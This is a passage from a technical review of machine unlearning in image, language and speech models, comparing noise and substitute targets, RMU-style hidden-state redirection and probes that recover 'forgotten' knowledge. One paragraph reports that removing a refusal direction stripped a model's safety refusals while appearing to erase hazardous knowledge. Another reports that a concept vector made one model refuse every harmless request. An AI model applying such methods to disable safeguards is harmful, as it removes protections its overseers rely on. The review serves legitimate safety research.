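How far a noise target is from the model's current output depends on where the noise enters training. For the same noisy picture, the model's noise predictions under two prompts differ by √(ᾱ_t/(1 − ᾱ_t)) times the difference between the clean pictures they imply. At step 500 of the usual schedule for small pictures, that factor is 0.29. If the clean pictures differ by 0.5 per value, switching to a substitute changes the prediction by about 0.15 per value, while using noise as the training label changes it by about 1.

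Using noise as the training image is a much milder change at that step. Its ideal prediction, √(1 − ᾱ_t) x_t, also differs from the original prediction by about 0.15 if the picture's values have a typical size of 0.5. The difference approaches 1 only towards the clean end of the diffusion process. The objection to distant targets therefore applies most strongly to noise labels.

Guidance makes noise labels riskier still. Heng and Soh sample Stable Diffusion with a guidance scale of 7.5, which corresponds to w = 6.5 in the formula given earlier. Suppose noise labels for "Brad Pitt" also shrink the prediction for a similar name by 7% and leave the unconditional prediction unchanged. At the noisiest steps the two predictions normally almost agree, so the guided prediction falls to

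7.5 × 0.93 − 6.5 ≈ 0.48

of its proper size. In the simplified model of partial training, that is about where noise starts to grow out of control. Without guidance, the prediction would have to shrink by half. A 7% shift towards a substitute would do little harm at these steps, because the predictions for different prompts are so similar there. This is a calculation and not a measured effect, but it gives one reason why noise labels may suit small models better than Stable Diffusion.

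### Does a smaller change preserve more?

*CoreUnlearn* (Zhao, Zhang and Yin, 2026) starts from the case for nearby targets. It states that a larger gap between the original model's predictions for the unwanted concept and for the target goes with worse preservation of the model's other abilities. The paper cites earlier work for this claim and doesn't measure the relationship itself.

One method aims to make a smaller change. It takes the difference between the predictions for the concept and for an empty prompt, and trains a small network to split it into four parts. The important part should change when the text changes but stay stable when the starting noise changes. Fine-tuning then pushes that part away from its original value, keeps the others in place, and stops once the part has moved by 3% of the size of the whole difference. The method has no fixed target and resembles gradient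 ascent confined to one part, with a stopping point.

On ten kinds of object in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a classifier recognised the erased object in 9.4% of pictures, down from 90.5% before erasure. It recognised other objects in 87.8% of pictures meant to show them. Kumari and colleagues' method, which uses a broader category as its target, scored 7.2% for erased objects and 82.9% for others. SDD, which uses an empty prompt, scored 9.4% and 82.1%. An empty prompt should usually be further from the erased object than a broader category is, yet these two methods preserved other objects almost equally well. The methods may differ in other ways, but the comparison gives little support to the idea that distance determines the outcome.

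The size of the permitted change mattered. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the limit from 3% to 6% for removing nudity, detections of exposed body parts fell from 227 to 80, compared with 815 for the original model. Recognition of ordinary objects fell only slightly, from 53.6% to 52.1%. The researchers acknowledge that their shallow erasure remains vulnerable to adversarial prompts, so a small change may also leave the concept easier to recover.

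### AutoAnchor's requirements for a target

Wen and colleagues argue that a good substitute must meet three requirements:

- It must not be a synonym. "Naked" is a poor target for "nude" because the two produce much the same pictures.
- It must be a related alternative. They reject Mickey Mouse as a target for "nude" because it gives the model no meaningful guidance.
- It must be close to the forgotten concept on the "data manifold", the thin region that realistic pictures occupy within the space of all possible pictures.

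Random noise meets the first requirement and fails the other two.

Their mathematical argument concerns the third. Stable Diffusion's compressed pictures each have 16,384 values, but realistic pictures may vary in only about 100 to 1,000 independent ways. Wen and colleagues split each unlearning update into a part that runs along the manifold of realistic pictures and a part that leaves it. In Theorem 1, they state that with an empty prompt or a badly chosen substitute, the part that leaves the manifold makes up nearly all of the update's squared length.

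The theorem mostly restates its assumption that these updates point in effectively random directions. If the manifold has 1,000 dimensions, a random update would have only about 6% of its squared length along it. But the difference between two predictions learned from real pictures need not be random. A later proof in the same paper assumes that the true difference lies entirely along the manifold and that only the network's errors lead away from it. A perfect model would then never leave the manifold, whichever prompt served as the target. The geometric intuition still counts against noise, because static is not a realistic picture, but the theorem adds little to that intuition.

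AutoAnchor finds a target automatically. A language model writes sentences that contain the concept and suggests replacement words. The method discards suggestions too close to the original, averages the rest, and adjusts the average vector until it directs the image model's attention to the same parts of the picture as the original concept does. This adds about 4% to 8% to the unlearning time.

Wen and colleagues put the learned target into seven existing methods. The table shows CLIP similarity for two of them. Similarity should be low for the erased concept and high for other concepts.

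| Method and target | Mickey Mouse: erased | Mickey Mouse: others | Van Gogh: erased | Van Gogh: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, empty prompt | 27.2 | 27.7 | 24.9 | 31.3 |
| ESD, learned target | 26.2 | 29.5 | 22.0 | 33.3 |
| Kumari and colleagues, chosen by hand | 28.5 | 29.4 | 30.9 | 32.7 |
| Kumari and colleagues, learned target | 26.1 | 31.6 | 25.0 | 35.0 |

The method that originally used a hand-picked substitute preserved other concepts better than the one that used the empty prompt, but it erased less. Switching to the learned target improved preservation and erasure for both methods. Some of the gains are small compared with the stated 5% margin of error, but the drop from 30.9 to 25.0 on Van Gogh is well outside it.

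AutoAnchor's own training procedure scored 18.8 and 34.8 on Mickey Mouse, far better than Kumari and colleagues' method with the same kind of target. Its forgetting loss also pulls the prediction for the concept towards the prediction for the learned target, so much of the advantage must come from other parts of the training.

Neither Wen and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues include pure noise among the targets they compare. Their results support choosing carefully among meaningful targets, but the conclusion that noise would do worse is an extrapolation.

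### What can go wrong with a substitute

Choosing a good substitute is hard. Wen and colleagues tried several targets for the word "grumpy". With Kumari and colleagues' method, similarity to the erased word (lower is better) ended at 32.3 for "angry", 32.2 for "quiet", 32.0 for an empty prompt and 31.3 for "tired". The best word was "cold", at 30.2, which few people would have guessed. It scored slightly better than the learned target, at 30.6, although Wen and colleagues write that their target beat every word.

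Choosing a substitute close in meaning to the erased concept doesn't reliably improve erasure. Averaging the suggested words and skipping the attention step raised similarity to Van Gogh's style from 30.9 to 31.3 under Kumari and colleagues' method, so the erasure became slightly worse. A learned vector removes the need to pick a word, but people can't read and approve it before the model uses it.

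People can also read a substitute as a comment on the person it replaces. Heng and Soh ran a second experiment in which requests for the two actors produced clowns, and added a footnote saying they didn't mean to call the actors clowns. They list the manual choice of a substitute as a limitation, and warn that someone could use the method to erase historical events. Noise implies nothing about the person, and nobody would mistake it for a genuine answer.

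### One replacement class or many

When a model is trained towards a substitute, it can answer every request for the forgotten concept with the same kind of image. *Forget Vectors at Play* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a CIFAR-10 generator that has forgotten horses. SalUn replaced horses with ships. SFR-on, which fine-tunes the whole network, produced pictures of almost uniform colour. The paper's own method produced natural pictures of several other classes.

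The method leaves the network unchanged. It learns one small pattern to add to every noisy picture and another to add to every class label, a total of 3,200 numbers for this model. One of its two possible targets is the original model's prediction for another class, drawn at random each time.

The averaging argument explains why such a target can give variety. Redrawn noise labels average to a constant, which can't guide the sampler to a picture, but redrawn classes average to a mixture of predictions for real pictures. At the noisiest steps, where the classes are still almost indistinguishable, this mixture is close to the correct prediction for a generator that draws the other nine classes equally often. The starting noise and the noise added during sampling can then determine which class emerges. The result is also closer to what a retrained model might do, since there is no reason for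 a generator trained without horses to produce a ship for every horse request.

Sun and colleagues erased five CIFAR-10 classes and five ImageNet classes, each in a separate run, and used a much larger generator for ImageNet. The table gives the average share of pictures that a classifier still recognised as the forgotten class, and FID on the retained classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10: recognised | CIFAR-10: average FID | ImageNet: recognised | ImageNet: range of FID |
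|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.6% | 18.9 | 99.9% | 24.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | 4.6% | 23.3 | 6.0% | 45.9–393.9 |
| SalUn | 0.6% | 20.6 | 54.1% | 15.2–408.1 |
| SFR-on | 1.5% | 19.7 | 0.0% | 13.6–23.3 |
| Forget vector | 0.3% | 18.7 | 1.2% | 16.9–19.1 |

The CIFAR-10 figures for Selective Amnesia and SalUn are identical to those in *Designing to Forget*, but they look better when compared with the original model's FID, which was already about 19. Selective Amnesia raised it by only 2.5 to 4.2 points for four of the classes, and by 9.8 for trucks.

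On ImageNet, Selective Amnesia badly damaged the retained classes in four of the five runs. If its target was noise, as in Heng and Soh's class-conditional models, this is a reason for caution about using noise in large generators, though the target may not be the cause. SalUn, which uses a substitute, reached an FID of 408 on one class and barely forgot another. Rehearsing 1,000 classes is also much harder than rehearsing ten.

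Two methods can also use the same substitute and give different results. Sun and colleagues trained both SalUn and their own method, the forget vector, on pictures of clothed people to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion. SalUn reduced detections of exposed body parts from 4,030 to 289, and the forget vector reduced them to 575. But SalUn lowered the score for how well pictures matched ordinary prompts from 26.6 to 25.0, while the forget vector lowered it only to 26.4. The forget vector needed varied captions among its retained prompts to keep the drop this small. In a smaller test, leaving them out increased the drop in this score from 0.05 points to 4.47.

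Choi and colleagues want requests for a forgotten class to produce a spread of other classes, and they treat noise-like output as a failure to avoid. They work with generators that produce an image in one pass. Their loss penalises images that resemble the forgotten class. A second term keeps the overall output close to the original model's, with an especially heavy penalty for images that the original model would almost never produce, such as noise. The method should therefore move requests to the remaining classes.

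Another option is to score the output and let training determine the replacement. Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 with reinforcement learning, giving a higher reward as a classifier becomes less confident that the picture shows the unwanted object. A second network estimates the final reward from half-finished pictures, and these estimates are used to identify which steps helped.

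This avoids having to choose a substitute, but the reward for removing objects doesn't rule out noise. The classifier must divide its confidence among 20 object classes, so static could earn a high reward whenever the classifier assigns it to any of the other 19. Spartalis and colleagues' test, in which noise was labelled as a bird, shows how easily that can happen. Limiting the size of each update may keep the model's pictures close to realistic, but the reward doesn't require realism.

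### When noise is still a reasonable choice

Noise makes the most sense when the model has a few well-separated classes and each request names only one of them, because static then doesn't spoil anything else the user asked for. Guidance also tends to be weaker in such models. By the earlier calculation, with w = 2, as in the CIFAR-10 tests by Sun and colleagues, a retained class's prediction can shrink by about 17% before noise starts to grow, compared with 7% for Stable Diffusion. Even in these models, noise has no clear advantage in image quality, and a random choice among the other classes seems to work at least as well.

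Noise can also be a reasonable target when no substitute is acceptable. A person who withdraws their likeness may object to a lookalike, and a milder version of some illegal content may still be illegal. In these cases, forgetting may be worth losing the rest of the picture. Using noise as the training image looks safer here than using it as the label, because the predictions then change much less at the noisiest steps.

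Some operators may want a visible refusal, so that users know the model has withheld something. Noise could serve this purpose, but a plain grey card would work as well and would look deliberate, whereas noise might look like a fault. An engineer could train the model to produce the card for the forgotten prompt. Both noise and the card reveal that someone removed the content, so neither suits a removal request that should stay private.

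## Does the idea work in language and speech models?

Language models output words rather than images, so noise has to be defined differently for them. Random words are the nearest equivalent. Language models train with cross-entropy, and they minimize that loss on randomly drawn words by giving every word the same probability. The model would then answer questions about the forgotten topic with gibberish. A widely used family of methods puts the randomness inside the network instead.

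### Pushing hidden states towards a random vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a vector of several thousand values that the next layer works from. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Nathaniel Li and others introduced in 2024, changes these states for text on the forgotten topic. (This is not the Li of the image-completion study.) Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, applied it in these steps:

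1. Pick a layer. They used the seventh layer of Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for every value in a hidden state, scale the resulting vector to length 1, and keep this vector u for the whole run.
3. Multiply u by a constant c, which was 6.5 for Zephyr.
4. Train the model to give every token of forgotten text the hidden state cu at that layer.
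5. At the same time, train it to keep its hidden states for other text close to those of a frozen model.

The loss is

α_f E ‖z_θ(x_f) − c u‖² + α_r E ‖z_θ(x_r) − z_0(x_r)‖²

where z_θ and z_0 are the hidden states of the model under training and of the frozen model. This is noise as label, applied to an internal response. Because u never changes, the network can match it exactly. At the minimum, the later layers would receive the same vector for every forgotten token and could not tell one from another.

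The forgotten text consisted of research papers related to biological weapons and online passages related to hacking. The retained text came from Wikipedia and had a weight α_r of 1,200. If α_f is 1 and the model can't distinguish a passage from the retained text, the best hidden state moves only 1/1,201 of the way towards the random vector.

Dang and colleagues also tested a Gaussian variant, Random Steering Vector (RSV), which adds noise to each state instead of replacing it. The target is z_0(x_f) + cε, where ε is a Gaussian vector scaled to length 1 and c is 10. If ε stays fixed, subtracting cε recovers the original state. Even perfect training would therefore leave all the information in that layer, and the model would fail only because its later layers were not trained on the shifted states. If ε changes at every step, the targets average to z_0(x_f), so the model should forget nothing.

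A later paper from the same group confirms this. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Zephyr on targets of this form and tested it on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and hacking. The original model answered 54.4% correctly, and guessing gives about 25%. A fixed random vector cut accuracy to 26.5%, while a vector redrawn at every step left it at 53.1%. With the fixed vector, the hidden states had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the original ones. If training reached its target, the added vector must have been about nine times as long as the original state.

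Redrawing the random vector should matter less in RMU itself. Its vectors have only positive values, so independent draws average to a vector 87% as long as each one, which would still give the model's activations a nonzero target.

### Forgotten words in harmless questions

Both methods do well on ordinary tests, but Dang and colleagues found that a single forgotten term can disrupt the answer to an unrelated question. In each question of MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, they replaced one wrong answer with the name of the Covid-19 virus, a frequent term in the forget set. A question about the facial nerve, for instance, then had a virus among its four answers. This should make the questions easier, and the original model did score slightly higher, but the unlearned models scored much lower.

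| Zephyr-7B | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with a forgotten term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4% | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| RMU | 28.2% | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| RMU with the remedy | 29.8% | 56.9% | 52.3% |
| RSV | 28.4% | 56.6% | 48.8% |
| RSV with the remedy | 29.6% | 57.1% | 56.4% |

The drop was larger in other models. After RMU, Llama-3-8B fell from 60.3% to 34.4% when the term appeared, and Mistral-7B fell from 58.2% to 27.2%, which is barely better than guessing. Scores on neighbouring subjects fell after RMU even without an inserted term. On college biology, Mistral scored 25.0% and Llama 34.7%. Retained text from Wikipedia probably did little to protect a subject so close to the forgotten one.

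Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a model to misbehave whenever a trigger appears. RMU trains the model to produce a particular hidden state whenever it reads the forgotten text, so words from that text become triggers wherever they occur. If this is right, a longer target vector should do more damage, and accuracy on the altered questions did tend to fall as c rose. The problem also occurs without random targets. Six methods that instead train the model to disfavour the forgotten text scored between 24.9% and 43.2% on the altered questions, below both RMU and RSV.

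The proposed remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, adds a little fresh Gaussian noise to the frozen model's hidden states for retained text, and the model being trained has to match these noisy states. This recovered 5 of the 12.5 points that separated RMU from the original model, and 7.6 of the 11 points for RSV.

The theory behind the remedy is weaker than these results. Dang and colleagues derive a formula for the probability that the added noise cancels the effect of a forgotten term, but its value never exceeds one half. They also assume that the finished model's hidden states are noisy, although the noise was only in the training targets. By the averaging argument, fresh noise around a target doesn't change the best response under squared error, so for RMU and RSV the benefit must come from how the noise affects the course of training.

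The remedy may simply weaken the forgetting. The experiments used the Adam optimiser, which makes less progress when gradients are erratic, and WMDP accuracy rose slightly in both cases. The reported results are also the best of ten noise strengths tried for each method. Two standard ways of limiting overfitting, weight decay and dropout, raised RMU's score on the altered questions to 49.7% and 49.4%, about half the remedy's gain. The remedy didn't help RMU against longer phrases from the forgotten texts. With 16-word phrases, accuracy was 41.8% without the remedy and 41.4% with it.

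### What else the target vector changes

*Beyond forgetting* replaced the random vector with vectors that correspond to a recognisable concept. To find one, the researchers collected two sets of prompts that differed in that concept, such as harmful and harmless instructions, and trained a simple classifier to separate their hidden states. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, gave the direction. They then added a multiple of this vector to the states of the forgotten text, as in RSV.

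The models still forgot, but they also changed in the direction of the concept:

| Behaviour, and concept used as target | Model | Original | Random vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless instructions (refusal) | Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Refuses harmless instructions (refusal) | Zephyr-7B | 8.6% | 9.6% | 37.5% |
| Picks the true answer (truthfulness) | Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 28.6% | 34.1% |
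| Calls negative film reviews positive (positive sentiment) | Zephyr-7B | 13.3% | 16.8% | 44.9% |
| Names a country's capital without being told the task (task instruction) | Mistral-7B | 11.9% | 7.7% | 70.4% |
| Solves school maths problems without examples (five worked examples) | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 6.8% | 47.2% |

Mistral already named 91.5% of capitals correctly when the prompt explained the task, and Qwen solved 81.8% of the maths problems when it saw five examples, so the last two rows don't show new knowledge. The vector seems to work like an instruction built into the weights. It can also lower performance on other tasks. Qwen's MMLU score fell from 71.8% to 58.7%.

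A related method removes a concept's direction from the forgotten states instead of adding it. When the concept was refusal, Llama's refusal rate for harmful instructions fell from 98.1% to 1.9%. Someone could therefore disable a model's safety training while appearing to remove dangerous knowledge, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

These effects also show that the training spreads beyond the forgotten text. The forgetting loss covers only that text, but Llama began refusing every harmless request in the test. Training toward a random target presumably spreads in the same way, but the random direction has no obvious meaning, so most tests don't detect the effect. The paper proves that a random direction is very likely to be almost perpendicular to the direction of any given concept. In a model with 4,096 values per state, at least 98.8% of random directions have a cosine similarity between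 −0.05 and 0.05 with the concept's direction.

A random vector can still be harmful. In one run, Mistral answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93.2% of positive film reviews, whereas the original model always gave one of the two. In the run for negative reviews, Mistral gave neither answer only 0.5% of the time. A random vector also doesn't always work. At the settings used for the maths test, it lowered Qwen's WMDP accuracy only from 64.4% to 58.8%.

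### How much the hidden states still hold

In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning in language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) classify redirecting hidden states as suppression rather than removal. Suppression is meant only to keep the forgotten material out of the model's answers, and the model may still encode it.

The 2025 paper by Dang and colleagues contains strong evidence for this view. At each layer, they compared the average hidden states of the unlearned and original models on questions about the forgotten topic, and removed the direction in which the two differed. Accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 28.0% to 64.0% for RMU and from 27.8% to 61.9% for RSV, compared with 64.5% for the original model. The test shows that almost all the knowledge was still there, though it isn't a practical attack because it requires the original model's weights. For RSV, this is expected, because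 its loss trains the model to produce a recoverable shift. For RMU, the result means that training stopped well short of the minimum of its loss, or that its effect on the forgotten papers did not fully carry over to questions about them.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, looked for leftover information without using the original model. They trained a new output layer to write answers directly from the hidden states at each depth of an unlearned model, using 80% of the questions the model was meant to forget, and tested it on the rest. They tested RMU with Zephyr-7B on the biology part of WMDP, and with a small Llama model on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. On TOFU, almost all the unlearning methods leaked more information through the model's hidden states than through its normal answers.

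RMU's result on biology depends on the test. It looked best on multiple-choice questions, where it had the lowest accuracy, at 31.2%, against 41.6% and 42.5% for two competing methods. But when the researchers trained output layers to write free answers from the hidden states, RMU leaked substantially more knowledge than those competitors. RMU had passed a simpler probe in earlier work, but that probe only had to choose among the listed answers, and a method can scramble the ranking of four options much more easily than it can remove the facts.

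On TOFU, RMU lowered the share of normal answers that contained the correct information from 26.7% to 17.4%. But when the researchers sampled 64 answers to each question, the leakage score was 96.7 for RMU, compared with 84.3 for the original model. RMU was the only method that made this score worse. Perhaps a disrupted model gives more varied answers, and 64 varied guesses are more likely to include a correct one. After brief retraining on some of the forgotten questions, the share of RMU's normal answers that contained the correct information returned to 26.4%.

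The TOFU comparison doesn't include a model that never saw the invented authors. Such a model would guess some nationalities and genres correctly, especially in 64 attempts, so the scores probably overstate how much specific knowledge survived. But the missing baseline doesn't explain why RMU leaked more than the original model.

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose targeting the information directly, by training output layers to extract the forgotten text from several depths of the model and changing the model so that they fail. On TOFU, this lowered the normal score to 13.0% and the 64-sample score to 73.7, so a good deal of the information still leaked. It also pushed the score on a membership test, which estimates whether a text was in the training data, from −1.8 to −104.6, while the other methods stayed between −3 and −7. A score that extreme could itself reveal what the model forgot.

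### Giving a forgotten speaker other voices

Some text-to-speech systems can copy a voice from a three-second recording, even if that voice was not in their training data. Retraining without a person's recordings therefore gives little protection. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues retrained one such system, VoiceBox, without the recordings of ten of its speakers. It still imitated them almost as well as before.

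When the system received a forgotten speaker's recording, Kim and colleagues wanted it to still read the requested text clearly, but in a different voice. They also wanted that voice to vary, because an attacker could reverse a consistent change, such as a higher pitch, and restore the original voice.

The ideal training data would be the same sentences, with the same timing, in many other voices, but no such recordings exist. When VoiceBox receives only text, however, it generates speech in a voice that depends on its random starting noise. Kim and colleagues therefore used a frozen copy of VoiceBox to generate speech from each text without a recording. They then trained the model to produce that speech, x̄, when it received the same text y with the forgotten speaker's recording r_f.

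VoiceBox works much like a diffusion model. It starts from noise x_0 and learns the direction from noise to speech. Leaving out a mask and a very small constant, the forgetting loss is

E ‖(x̄ − x_0) − v_θ((1 − t) x_0 + t x̄, y, r_f, t)‖²

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean speech). This has the same structure as noise as training image, except that the replacement is real speech. The new voice is part of the mixture that the network receives, so the network can learn to produce many voices. The forgetting loss had a weight of 0.8, and ordinary training on other speakers had 0.2.

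The table shows results for the ten forgotten speakers and for other speakers whose voices were not in the training data. Similarity measures how closely the generated voice matches the recording, and the error rate is the share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong.

| Method | Forgotten: similarity | Forgotten: word errors | Others: similarity | Others: word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
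| Original model | 0.708 | 2.1% | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retrained without the speakers | 0.687 | 2.2% | 0.643 | 2.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.402 | 5.0% | 0.437 | 6.1% |
| Maximising the divergence from the original model | 0.179 | 47.2% | 0.408 | 5.2% |
| Random voices from the frozen model | 0.169 | 2.4% | 0.631 | 2.5% |

A similarity of 0.169 is about what two unrelated speakers score. For other speakers, similarity fell by only 2.8%. Human listeners, however, rated the quality of speech for forgotten speakers 0.45 points lower than the original model's. For other speakers the difference was 0.02 points, well within the margin of error.

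Maximising the divergence reduced similarity almost as much, but Kim and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to produce inaudible noise for the forgotten speakers. Similarity alone can't distinguish a different voice from no voice, just as unlearning accuracy can't distinguish a bird from static. The method had no target and its training became unstable, so this is not a fair test of noise as a target.

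The researchers also propose a score for how random the new voices are. The original model, which copies voices faithfully, already scores 0.846, and the score rose only to 0.871, so the measure doesn't seem very sensitive.

The method also worked on a speaker who was not in the training data, reducing similarity from 0.678 to 0.186. But as with single photographs, the model has to recognise a forgotten voice to avoid it, so a disguised recording might go undetected. Kim and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that protecting one person could restrict others who sound similar.

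### What is random in each case

| Method | What is random | Fixed or redrawn | Response to forgotten content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Amnesia, small image models | The training picture | Redrawn | Static |
| SAFEMax | The label | Redrawn, on the most likely reading | Static |
| RMU | One target for all hidden states | Fixed | Wrong or incoherent text |
| RSV | One shift added to every hidden state | Fixed, judging by the later test | Wrong or incoherent text |
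| Kim and colleagues | The voice of the target speech | Redrawn | Clear speech in varying voices |

Among the methods that redraw the noise target, only Selective Amnesia and the speech method give the network information about each new target, so the network can learn how the targets vary only with these two methods.

The speech output stays usable because a request contains a text and a voice, and Kim and colleagues randomise only the voice. The closest counterpart in images is therefore the forget vector of Sun and colleagues, which uses randomly drawn replacement classes instead of noise.
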